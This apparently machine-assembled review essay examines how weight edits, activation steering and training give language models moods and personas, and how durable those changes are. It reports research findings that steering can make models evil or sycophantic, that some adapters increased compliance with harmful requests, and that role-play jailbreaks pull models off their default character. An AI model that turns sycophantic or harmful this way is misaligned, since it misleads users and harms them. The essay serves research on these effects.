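An edit to the weights takes up no room in the conversation, so the deletion could not remove it. The test gives little evidence about gradual fading, because the prompt's effect didn't fade either while the prompt was present. Software can also keep the system prompt and delete the oldest messages after it. Twenty-three copies of the prompt took up 40% of the window, so one copy needs about 140 tokens, or less than 2% of the window.

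Forty turns are also weak support for "indefinitely", since only about four of them came after the window had filled. Xu and Sheng don't say how many conversations they ran, and they report no quality ratings for the later turns, so a model that repeated one gloomy sentence would still have passed.

The sudden drop to 0% is odd because language models usually continue in the style of the text before them, and the context window still held dozens of the model's own pessimistic replies when the prompt disappeared. Xu and Sheng don't explain why those replies had no influence.

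Running an edited model through the dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues would be a harder test, because their characters faded even though the instruction stayed in the context window. The characters' scores on a Big Five questionnaire moved from their intended profiles towards those of the model with no character.

### Keeping the text fluent

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3 8B towards five concepts, one at a time, for 20 turns. After the first question, the user asked only general follow-ups that didn't name the subject. A judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for adherence to the concept and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both.

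With the ordinary difference between averages, the share of replies that passed fell from 36% at the first turn to 10% at the last, because the model got stuck in repetitive loops. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71% because the concept faded, though the text stayed fluent.

The paper's own steering method did best, falling from 93% to 80%. It removes unwanted content from the direction before steering. It first measures how far the concept's average activation lies from the average of all the concepts, then keeps only the directions in which examples of the target concept spread out more around that overall average than examples of the other concepts do.

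Suppose the first of two coordinates represents tone and the second topic. The average squared distance from the centre is 10 for tone and 5 for topic in the target examples, but 1 and 8 in the others. The differences are 9 and −3, so the method keeps tone and discards topic, changing a steering vector of (3, 2) to (3, 0). In a separate test, the researchers took about 90% of the examples from one group of topics. The steering direction had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction before filtering and 0.07 after.

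These results matter for weight edits because Xu and Sheng also use a plain difference between averages, and their edit acts on every token of the conversation. An edited model could therefore stay gloomy while its writing gets worse. But the steering experiment may exaggerate this risk because its concepts came from a general benchmark rather than a set of moods. Its model also always chose the most likely next token, which encourages repetitive loops, whereas Xu and Sheng sampled with more randomness.

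Steering a model at every token can also lose its effect over a long conversation. *DIAL* (2026) describes a trained method that steers this way. Over turns 2 to 10, the method scored 0.65 points lower than on the same requests asked separately, and by turn 10 its overall score was 0.75. A version trained with earlier conversation turns in half of its examples stayed between 1.33 and 1.49. Directions for mood edits usually come from single questions, so deriving them from longer conversations might help too.

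### Instructions that contradict the edit

Perin and colleagues showed that edits removing an unwanted trait can withstand prompts that demand it. Neither they nor Xu and Sheng report the reverse test, which would involve installing gloom and then telling the model to be cheerful.

The formulas suggest that a user might override a mood installed by an amplifying edit more easily than one installed by a constant bias. In the running example, the unprompted model has a reading of 2.8 along the gloom direction. Suppose that a cheerful prompt lowers it to −1. Ignoring feedback between layers, an amplifying edit of strength 1.2 multiplies this by 2.2 and gives −2.2, which strengthens the prompt's effect. A bias that adds 5 units gives 4 instead, so the model stays gloomy.

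*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) offers a protocol that researchers could adapt. One copy of a model plays an assistant with a malicious system prompt while steering pushes it towards better behaviour. A second, unsteered copy plays the user. In the honesty test, the assistant is hiding several facts about a failure, and the user asks about one per turn for five turns. In the compassion test, a distressed user seeks support for ten turns.

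The protocol also measures repetition by counting sentences that closely resemble earlier ones and repeated short word sequences. Both counts rise in any long conversation, so the researchers compare them with the counts from an unsteered model. A test of a gloomy edit against a cheerful prompt would need the same comparison.

### Why the style disappears when the model declines

An edit can lose its effect even without an opposing instruction. Xu and Sheng's edited models lost their style when they declined harmful requests. Xu and Sheng think a stronger refusal direction masks the style, and that safety-related directions may generally take precedence over stylistic ones.

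This may happen because Llama models rescale each block's input from the residual stream to a standard size, so a large component makes the others relatively smaller. Suppose the style component has length 6 and everything else, at right angles to it, has length 8. The whole vector then has length 10, and the style component is 60% of that. If declining adds another component of length 24 at right angles to both, the total length becomes 26 and the style component's share falls to 23%.

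But two other explanations don't require safety to have special priority. The activations behind a refusal may contain little of the style for an edit to amplify. Stock phrases may also be so predictable that a moderate edit can't change the next word. Consistent with this second explanation, models edited to answer in another language still used English for specialist terms such as "blockchain" when users asked questions in English.

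A model can decline a request and keep its style, as the trained characters of Maiya and colleagues did. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could first measure the style reading while the edited model declines. A low reading would mean that the edit had little to amplify. If the reading is high but the text is plain, they could test harmless stock replies, such as the model telling the user that it can't check today's weather. If the gloom disappears there too, predictable wording is the better explanation. If it disappears only from refusals, that would support the hypothesis of a dominant safety direction.

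### Models that correct themselves

A model may also break off an answer that has gone wrong and start again. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards unrelated topics. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break activations into many separate features. They set the steering strength so that a model's first attempt would score about 30 out of 100.

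In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability while being steered towards body positions. It began to describe standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. This second attempt scored 75, although it included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1%. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that returned to the subject without saying so.

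Much of this self-correction seems to come from the model reading the text already written. When an unsteered copy of Llama 3.3 70B received the off-topic opening as if it were its own, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, compared with half of the steered ones. Steering therefore isn't needed to trigger a correction, and it makes corrections less likely to succeed.

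Another test was designed to find what keeps a steered model on topic after a correction. Without opening text, its answers scored 8.7 for relevance. An on-topic opening raised the score to 30.4, and the model's own corrected text raised it to 54.5. On-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether the rest comes from the particular wording of the correction or from internal resistance to steering.

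These experiments used runtime steering and off-topic subjects, so they provide little direct evidence about mood edits. A gloomy answer to a question about the moon stays on topic, so the model may have nothing to correct. An edited model also processes the earlier text with changed weights.

Instructions may make a model more likely to correct itself. When Llama 3.3 70B was told to stop if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Telling a gloomy model to stop if it notices itself becoming gloomy would be a more demanding test of the edit than asking for cheerfulness.

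### Transfer to unfamiliar tests

Perin and colleagues checked whether their edits had any effect outside the questions used to build and tune them. They tested the evil edit on Moral Stories (short scenarios about right and wrong), the hallucination edit on TruthfulQA, and the sycophancy edit on questions in which a user's opinions might sway the model. Each cell gives the score with the trait added, with no edit and with the trait removed.

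| Test | Expected change when the trait is added | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | Lower | 45.7 / 50.1 / 55.5 | 44.8 / 48.7 / 53.3 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answer ranked first | Lower | 35.0 / 37.6 / 39.2 | 28.3 / 48.0 / 52.8 |
| TruthfulQA, probability of truthful answers | Lower | 52.0 / 54.5 / 56.3 | 42.9 / 64.7 / 69.0 |
| Sycophancy, language research | Higher | 97.9 / 95.3 / 92.1 | 95.1 / 93.4 / 88.0 |
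| Sycophancy, philosophy | Higher | 94.4 / 91.2 / 88.2 | 98.8 / 98.4 / 97.0 |
| Sycophancy, politics | Higher | 82.7 / 83.5 / 75.3 | 78.4 / 80.1 / 80.3 |

On Llama, 11 of the 12 changes went in the expected direction, mostly by 2 to 6 points. On Qwen, 10 did, and both exceptions were on political sycophancy. This consistency is encouraging, but the results aren't independent. For example, both TruthfulQA scores come from the same questions, and all three sycophancy tests use the same pair of edits.

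The changes are small compared with the trait scores. On Llama, the evil edit raised the judge's score from 0 to 63 but lowered the Moral Stories score by only 4.4 points. The hallucination edit had a similar gap between its trait score and its effect on TruthfulQA.

Limited room for change explains part of the gap. Llama already scored 95 on one of the sycophancy tests, so an edit could add at most five points. But the removal edit had plenty of room to lower the three scores and lowered them by only 3 to 8 points, even though it had cut the judge's sycophancy score from 92 to 15 when prompts demanded the trait.

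The two kinds of test also seem to measure different things. Unedited Llama scored 4 out of 100 for sycophancy in its written answers, but between 83 and 95 on these tests. A model can side with the user when it chooses between fixed answers and still write without flattery.

Small changes can also add up when a model writes its own text. Suppose an answer has ten places where a gloomy remark could appear, and an edit raises the chance of one at each place from 5% to 20%. The chance of at least one gloomy remark then rises from 40% to 89%. A test that compares prepared answers doesn't measure this effect because the model isn't building on its own words.

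The gap therefore suggests that the edits change a model's writing far more than its judgments about prepared answers, though it doesn't prove that the traits are superficial. Running the same tests with a system prompt that tells the model to be evil would help explain the gap. A 30-point change in the Moral Stories score would suggest that the edit is narrow, while a change of only five points would suggest that the test is insensitive. Judges could also rate written answers on unfamiliar subjects, to distinguish the effect of changing the subject from the effect of changing the format. None of these tests covers an ordinary mood such as gloom.

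### Does further training erase the edit?

After Xu and Sheng gave their edited models preference training, 96% of answers still showed the style, compared with 95% before. However, they made the training examples separately for each style, so the training rewarded the style that the edit had installed. The result therefore doesn't show whether the style would survive training that didn't reward it. Testing that would require training the edited model on something unrelated, such as programming or customer service.

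Most research on this question concerns facts rather than traits. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) edited facts in several models, then fine-tuned the models on common-sense questions or questions that require combining facts. They tested 254 configurations, varying the model, editing method and kind of training. The table shows how many edits worked before and after training on the common-sense questions. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are editing methods that write facts directly into the weights.

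| Edit | Before training | After adapter training | After training all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 facts, Llama 2 7B | 93% | 50% | 24% |
| MEMIT, 100 facts, Llama 2 7B | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 facts, Llama 2 7B | 49% | 49% | 14% |
| MEMIT, 1,000 facts, GPT-J 6B | 99% | 85% | 99% |
| MEMIT, 1,000 facts, GPT-2 XL | 78% | 44% | 81% |

How well edits survived further training varied widely. Training all the weights destroyed most of the edits in Llama 2 but hardly affected those in GPT-J. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) likewise reports that the damage depends on the editing method and the training task, even when the training data contain nothing about the edited facts.

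Cheng and colleagues also found that training only the layers they had not edited removed the effects of more edits than training every layer. The edited weights hadn't changed, but the model no longer used them in the same way. Keeping an edit in the weights therefore doesn't guarantee that its effect will survive further training.

Fact edits are an imperfect guide to how well mood edits survive further training. A mood should be more robust in one respect, because it can weaken and still be noticeable, while a fact edit has to produce one exact answer. But training on common-sense questions doesn't contradict an edited fact about a company's headquarters, whereas every cheerful or neutral answer in a training set contradicts a gloomy mood. The gloomy model gives such answers a lower probability, so training on them pushes directly against the edit. If the edit adds α r kᵀ to a matrix,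 an adapter on that matrix could in principle cancel it with a single rank-one change, −α r kᵀ.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) examines traits instilled by training. These traits mostly persisted or faded over repeated rounds of fine-tuning on synthetic data. Repeated preference training could strengthen them, but not when each round restarted from the original model. These results don't show whether a trait installed by editing the weights directly would last as long.

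No published study appears to have tested whether a mood edit survives further training. Glass and colleagues ask in their title whether fine-tuning undoes steering, but they amplified a direction for short answers. To test a mood edit, researchers could make three gloomy models with similar trait scores, one by amplification, one by a training-free task vector and one by preference training. They would then train all three, along with the original model, on the same neutral data and measure gloom and coherence at regular intervals.

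Researchers should also track the reading along the gloom direction. If both the reading and the trait score fell, training would have cancelled the edit. If the reading stayed high while the text became cheerful, training would have stopped later layers from responding to it. Repeating the experiment with the edited matrices frozen would show how much of the loss of the trait comes from changes elsewhere in the model.

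### Quantization

Many people quantize models, rounding the weights to save memory. A 4-bit format allows each weight only 16 values within a given range. *CACHE-UK* (Lakra and Feng, 2026) argues that rounding can erase an edit if it changes the weights by less than the gap between neighbouring values. The paper's experiment supports this only weakly, because it edited one small model after quantizing it and ran a single sequence of edits.

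The argument is also less worrying for an edit made before quantization. If the 16 values span six standard deviations of the weights, the gap between neighboring values is 6/15, or 0.4 standard deviations. An edit with 4% of the matrix's norm typically changes a weight by about 0.04 standard deviations, a tenth of a gap. Most weights still round to the same value as before, but about one in ten crosses a boundary and moves by a full gap. The average change is still a tenth of a gap, so much of the edit should survive when a matrix multiplication sums over thousands of weights.

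Experiments on factual edits show that the quantization method affects how well an edit survives. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, combined three ways of editing Llama 3 8B with two 4-bit quantization methods. With AWQ, edit success was at least 0.92 out of 1, whether they edited or quantized first. With GPTQ, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.84 even in the better order. MMLU scores barely differed between the combinations, so a general benchmark might not reveal that a quantized model had lost an edit. To test a mood edit, researchers could quantize the edited model with both methods and compare its trait and coherence scores with those of the full-precision version.

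## Comparisons with trained character: how deep personality lies

Maiya and colleagues trained each of their characters on about 14 million tokens of text, while a weight edit can give a similar model a new manner with one calculation. Training may produce a different kind of character than editing does, depending on how deep personality lies in a model.

### Two readings of an easy edit

On the shallow reading, a model's character is a setting that a prompt or an edit can change. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, makes a model predict text by all sorts of writers. To continue a sarcastic letter or a frightened diary well, the model has to keep track of the sarcasm or the fear, so it learns to write in many different manners. Later training only has to make one of them the default. This account fits the amounts of text involved. Pretraining for Olmo 3 7B, an open model,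 covered about 6 trillion tokens, roughly 400,000 times as many as Maiya and colleagues used for a character.

On the deep reading, trained character runs through the whole model and depends on what the model knows and values. Besides using warm words, a caring assistant recognizes that a question about sleeping pills may come from someone in distress, and it tells a user bluntly that a business plan will fail when kindness requires it. Training can adjust every layer so that the model responds to each situation differently, but an edit along one direction pushes the model the same way in every situation. The edit therefore copies only what caring answers have in common, which is mostly their wording.

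### Trait directions early in pretraining

The shallow reading implies that trait directions should exist before anyone trains the model to be an assistant. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* tests this for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour on 17 saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, the earliest from 4.2 billion tokens into pretraining. Pretrained models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex as, for example, either malicious or ethical, and had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". They then filtered and averaged much as Perin and colleagues did.

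Usable directions appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. At 21 billion tokens, steering towards evil made the model continue a sentence about business competitors by having a character named Alex kill them. The early directions still raised trait scores when added to the finished chat model, which had since gone through the rest of pretraining and three stages of later training. In a separate check on the pretrained versions, random directions of the same size had almost no effect.

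The evil direction reached its full effect almost at once in pretraining, while the humour direction barely worked even by the end. Later training mostly changed how strongly the model responded. Training on example answers weakened only impoliteness, and preference training then weakened evil and sycophancy. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the persona and later training only adjusts its strength.

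That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the measurements. The earliest usable directions had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the mature directions from the end of pretraining, and the steering was very strong. For evil, the researchers added a vector 55% as long as a typical activation in the finished model. At a cosine of 0.3, the component of that vector along the mature direction is about 17% as long as a typical activation. In the emotion experiments on Claude, 5% was enough to change decisions. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but an early direction could work only through its small overlap with the mature one, which would mean that only part of the direction persisted.

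In a second model, Apertus 8B, the result was weaker for the evil trait. The earliest saved version came from 210 billion tokens into pretraining, 1.4% of the total. Directions from early versions mostly worked on the finished model too, but evil directions from before 13 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect.

Three of the four traits are also faults that developers usually try to suppress. A model needs some representation of cruelty to write a convincing villain, whatever its own default character is. The study therefore shows that models represent the traits of many characters early in training, but not how later training combines those traits into an assistant's character.

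### An assistant made from 36 vectors

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a report on the forum LessWrong, examines the assistant character itself. The experimenter froze the weights of Qwen3 4B Base, a pretrained model with no chat training, and trained one vector for each of its 36 layers to add to the activations as the model ran. Together the vectors contain about 92,000 numbers, compared with four billion in the model. A larger version used three vectors per layer. Training used between 100 and 20,000 example conversations and took at most about three hours per run on a home graphics card.

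The steered model answered questions and consistently referred to itself as an AI assistant. On 25 short tasks graded by another language model, the best versions scored close to the official chat model. Their main weakness was failing to end their turn. One of the better versions typically went six to eight exchanges before it also began writing the user's lines.

Unlike the trait directions in earlier sections, these 36 vectors come from training. The earlier directions are differences between average activations, so they describe how a model's activations already vary. Training adjusts the vectors to whatever values make the example conversations more likely, and the vectors can work in combination. The result therefore doesn't prove that the pretrained model already had a measurable "assistant" direction.

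The training added only a few dozen constant vectors, which can hardly store the capital of France or a separate rule for each kind of question, so the frozen weights must have supplied nearly all of that. A bias can store a constant vector, as the mathematical section explained, so the same change could in principle become a permanent weight edit.

The evaluation was informal, and the experimenter's impressions sometimes disagreed with the scores. Nobody tried to talk the model out of its role. The experiment also began from the guess that recent pretrained models already know a lot about AI assistants. If their pretraining text included many chatbot conversations, they had already learned the assistant's manner, among others. That fits the view that trained character is shallow in recent models, but it is weaker evidence about how the first assistants acquired theirs.

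*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* reaches a similar conclusion by masking weights, using small sets of examples to choose which weights to keep for each persona. But choosing which of several billion weights to switch off is a flexible way to change a model, so the choice may create part of each persona rather than reveal what was already there.

If character is only a matter of selection, steering should do as well as training. Feng and colleagues report that it did on PersonalityBench, where steering scored 9.60 and supervised fine-tuning, which they treat as the upper limit, scored 9.61. This is good evidence about how strongly a trait can show in answers to personality questions, but much weaker evidence about character, because a model that had learned only the vocabulary of kindness could also score well.

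### The orchid botanist

The edit that failed to produce a botanist specializing in subtropical orchids is an obvious case for the view that personality lies deep. Xu and Sheng report that prompted models did show the expertise, so the knowledge was in the model and the edit failed to bring it out.

Averaging may be partly responsible, as with anakin87's Italy prompt. If Xu and Sheng used their usual 10,000 general instructions, few would have concerned plants.

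Unlike a fixed direction, a prompt also leaves text in the conversation, so the attention blocks can use the word "orchids" whenever a question makes it relevant.

The failure is good evidence that one average direction can't make a model draw on a body of knowledge, but it is weak evidence about temperament, because being a botanist is mostly a matter of knowledge. A nervous junior doctor would be a better test case, because nervousness and medical knowledge both affect how such a doctor answers a question about a dose. Researchers could check whether an edit made the model more careful about the right drugs or only made it stammer.

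### Trained character under pressure

Maiya and colleagues compared trained characters with system prompts and steering based on the same written descriptions. In their first test, they added instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY" to users' questions. Prompted characters often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant. Steering preserved the character well on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but poorly on Qwen 2.5 7B. Fully trained characters did best on average across the three models.

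The second test compared only two stages of training. In this test, the original model writes the first answer and the modified model continues. The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 scores for recognizing the character. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The last two rows show how often a judge found the trained model's answer more coherent than the answer it was compared with.

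| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In character after "Tell me more", preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In character after "Tell me more", full character training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than the prompted model | 89% | 93% | 57% |
| More coherent than the steered model | 78% | 94% | 82% |

Maiya and colleagues take the full method's higher F1 scores as a sign that its introspective transcripts make the character deeper. A simpler possibility is that the model improved at the second turn of a conversation because the transcripts included 2,000 conversations of ten turns each, while the preference training used single questions and answers. Training the model on ten-turn dialogues without introspection would separate the two explanations.

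The first test has a different problem. One of its eight instructions, "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style," is a reasonable request, and a sarcastic model that ignores it is being disobedient. People with a settled character can drop a mannerism when asked and still keep their values. A better test of the deep reading would ask a caring model for a neutral tone and then check whether its advice was still caring.

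The coherence comparison probably favours training. GLM 4.5 Air, which judged the answers, also wrote the ones that the trained models learned to imitate. The steering also covered the middle three-quarters of the layers, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues got far more readable text on Llama by steering two middle layers than by steering all the layers. Maiya and colleagues set the steering strengths by hand, at 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma, so a poor setting could explain some of the failures on Qwen.

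Even so, the sample answers differ in a way that a better steering strength might not fix. When a user suggested that vaccines are a way for doctors to make money, only the trained sarcastic Llama aimed its sarcasm at what the user had said, congratulating them on "another brilliant observation from the depths of internet research". The steered one shouted in capitals about a "SCIENTIFIC MASTERPIECE OF GENIUS" and then broke down into an endless hyphenated word.

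Trained malice can be just as specific. When a user was fed up with their husband, the trained "misaligned" Llama used no sinister words, but asked which parts of the marriage felt suffocating and offered to explore whether anything justified staying. Trained characters also kept their voices when they declined a request, whereas Xu and Sheng's edited models lost their style. These examples favour the deep reading, but the researchers selected them and did not compare them with a weight edit.

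### Preferences and knowledge after training

Maiya and colleagues also looked for changes beyond the traits they had described. They told a model to adopt one of two traits without naming its choice, had it answer an ordinary user's question, and asked a judge which trait it had picked. They ranked about 150 traits by how often the model picked them across 25,000 such answers. Before training, Gemma often adopted excitable or even anxious traits, while Qwen tended to adopt methodical and formal ones. The average rank correlation among the three models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after they were all trained on the same "loving" character.

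Traits opposed to the new character also became less popular, although the written descriptions focused on desired behaviour. The researchers infer that a model learns the general character a description implies as well as the behaviours it states. That may be right, but simply shifting a model along one direction also changes other traits, and Ong and colleagues measured such side effects. The test would be more informative if researchers also ran it on steered and edited models whose answers were equally loving.

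Results on knowledge are more suggestive. Training Llama to be "misaligned" lowered its MMLU score from 67.4 to 53.9 and its score on a set of school science questions from 59.2 to 41.9. Perin and colleagues' evil edit left MMLU unchanged, so it apparently didn't affect factual answers as the training did. However, the misaligned character's description called for misleading information, and many of its training examples contained subtle errors. And Qwen's MMLU score hardly changed after the same training.

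Benign characters had side effects as well. On Qwen, both the "loving" character and "flourishing", which puts the good of humanity first, lowered the TruthfulQA score by about seven points and raised the score on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, by more than ten. There is no obvious reason for kindness to improve pronoun resolution, so some of these changes may come from how the trained model handles a test's format.

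### How loosely models hold their default character

The deep reading also implies that an assistant's default character should be hard to dislodge. *The Assistant Axis* examines this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had each model play 275 roles and averaged its activations for each role. The main axis of variation ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default assistant lay close to the consultants' end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant's average activations and the average over the roles.

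Part of this axis existed before chat training. The researchers extracted it from two chat models and used it to steer the pretrained versions as they completed phrases such as "My job is to". With steering, the completions described therapists and consultants more often and religious callings less often. The assistant seems to have inherited something from the helpful people in the pretraining text, which fits the shallow reading.

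To study drift, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. These simulated users did not try to break the assistant's character. The tested models stayed near their default during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it when a user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature.

A model's position on the axis depended heavily on the user's latest message, so the word "drift", which suggests a slow slide, only partly fits. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A change of subject might therefore bring the model back. The researchers conclude that later training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant's region.

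The assistant character affects how a model behaves, even though the model is only loosely tied to it. The further a model was from the assistant end of the axis after one turn, the more often it gave a harmful answer on the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Limiting how far Qwen and Llama could move away from that end cut harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four ability tests. The role also mattered. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

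The opening section defines depth as resistance to removal and connection to other behaviour. The default character in these models meets only the second part of this definition, because it is easy to change and the model's conduct changes with it. The emotion directions in Claude behaved in much the same way. Someone who holds the shallow reading can accept this by saying that selecting a character also selects its values. But then being easy to switch no longer implies that a character is only a matter of tone, and a developer has more reason to worry about a careless mood edit.

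### Trained changes that work like dials

Some trained weight changes can be scaled and reversed much like a trait direction. They are a useful comparison because they share the convenience of a training-free edit but are learned from examples.

In contrastive weight steering, researchers fine-tune two copies of a model, one on answers that show a trait and one on answers that show its opposite. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's and add a multiple of the difference to the original model. Suppose the first copy changes two weights by (3, 2) and the second changes them by (−1, 2). The shared change of 2 may reflect something both sets of examples have in common, such as short answers. Subtraction removes the shared change and leaves (4, 0).

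The training examples came from system prompts like those used to find trait directions, so steering and training started from similar information. On sycophancy tests that differed more from the training questions, activation steering was surprisingly weak. Training worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer as well as its tone. Steering towards evil also carried over less well to multiple-choice questions about ethics than training did. When the model reasoned in writing before answering, steering caused more mismatches between the reasoning and the final choice.

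This is the most direct support for the claim that a direction copies the surface of a trait. The experiments didn't include weight orthogonalization, though, so they don't establish that the claim holds for that method. Training also doesn't always express a trait more strongly. In Perin and colleagues' tests, a fine-tuned weight change was more effective than the direct edit at adding evil but less effective at adding hallucination and sycophancy.

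*Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) applies task arithmetic, the method behind Perky Pat, by fine-tuning one model per trait and subtracting the pretrained weights. No opposite model cancels what the training examples share, so in the example above the difference would keep (3, 2), including any change unrelated to personality.

They add multiples of these differences to pretrained models and to models that others have adapted to different tasks. To combine several traits, they use merging methods that reduce conflicts between the changes. One of these, TIES-Merging, moves each weight only in the direction with the larger total change. If one trait would change a weight by 0.4 and another by −0.1, ordinary addition gives 0.3, while TIES-Merging drops the −0.1 and keeps 0.4. If a trait still appears after being transferred to another model, it is at least partly separable from the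 rest of the original model.

*Persona Cartography* (2026) applies the idea to the Big Five traits in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using a version of Maiya and colleagues' method to train adapters that raise or lower each trait. Larger multiples of an adapter generally gave a stronger trait, combined adapters had roughly additive effects, and moderate strengths preserved scores on ability tests. Multiplying an adapter by −1 reversed its effect, much as one would expect on the shallow reading.

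But turning the adapters up or down changed behavior as well as style. The neuroticism adapters affected how much frustration a model showed over unsolvable puzzles, and the agreeableness adapters affected sycophancy. Lowering agreeableness also made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests more often.

To check the comparison with direct edits, the researchers trained a control adapter on a description instructing the model not to vary on any of the five traits. This control still changed how often Llama apologized for mistakes it hadn't made, almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. Some of what looks like a deep effect of trained character may therefore come from the training procedure.

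In the second, they cut the adapters from 64 pairs of input and output directions per matrix to one, and the traits stayed strong. A single pair is a rank-one edit, the same form that weight orthogonalization uses, so being rank-one can't be what makes a direct edit superficial, at least for these traits. Training sets the input and output directions separately for each matrix, while orthogonalization uses the same output direction everywhere and takes its input direction from the existing weights. The difference in depth may come from how well the directions are chosen.

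### Control and storage

A thermostat controls the temperature of a house, but the boiler produces the heat, and the pipes and radiators distribute it. Turning the thermostat up warms the rooms, turning it down cools them, and disconnecting it may leave them cold, but these effects don't show that the heat is in the thermostat. Holding a bag of ice against the thermostat's sensor would also warm the house, even though the ice produces no heat.

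It is also easy to mistake a direction that controls a trait for the place where the trait is stored. If an edit along one direction makes a model gloomy, this shows that later layers respond to that direction by producing gloomy text. The ability to find something bleak in a subject such as a birthday party may lie almost anywhere in the weights. Removing the direction doesn't locate the trait either, because it may only block the signal to those later layers. Xu and Sheng's edits support the claim that one dimension is enough to control how strongly some styles appear. This is narrower than their claim that stylistic features lie in a "one-dimensional subspace".

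Several different directions in a model can bring out the same trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes three directions for evil in Olmo, one built from descriptions of a character, one from dialogues and one from stories. The cosines between them were all below 0.5, yet each direction made the model's text more evil, usually on the other two kinds of prompt as well as its own.

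There could still be a single location if the three directions share a part that produces all of the steering effect. If each pair has a cosine of 0.45, each direction could consist of a common part of length √0.45, or 0.67, plus a part of its own at right angles. Pooling the three kinds of text should then have strengthened the common part, but the pooled direction steered no better on average than the best single one. This is only weak evidence against a shared part, because the scores varied a lot from answer to answer.

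Better evidence would come from experiments in which the two readings predict different results.

| Experiment | Result that favours the shallow reading | Result that favours the deep reading |
|---|---|---|
| Match an edited and a trained model on trait score, then give both unfamiliar decisions | They make the same choices | They sound alike but choose differently |
| Remove the trait direction from a model with a trained character | Its manner and its choices both return to those of the original model | Its wording changes but its choices remain |
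| Replace a trained adapter with the best constant vector at each layer | The character survives | Responses that depend on the situation disappear |
| Build the direction for a trained character from the pretrained model alone | It reproduces the character | It reproduces only general traits such as warmth |

Each experiment also needs a random direction of the same size as a control, and the second needs a coherence check.

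Maiya and colleagues have published their adapters, so other researchers could run most of these tests without training a character first. They could start with the "loving" Llama and remove the direction that separates it from the ordinary Llama, then repeat the ranking of 150 traits and ask both models for advice on a friend's reckless plan. If the altered model's rankings and advice matched the ordinary model's, there would be little reason to think this character ran deeper than one direction.
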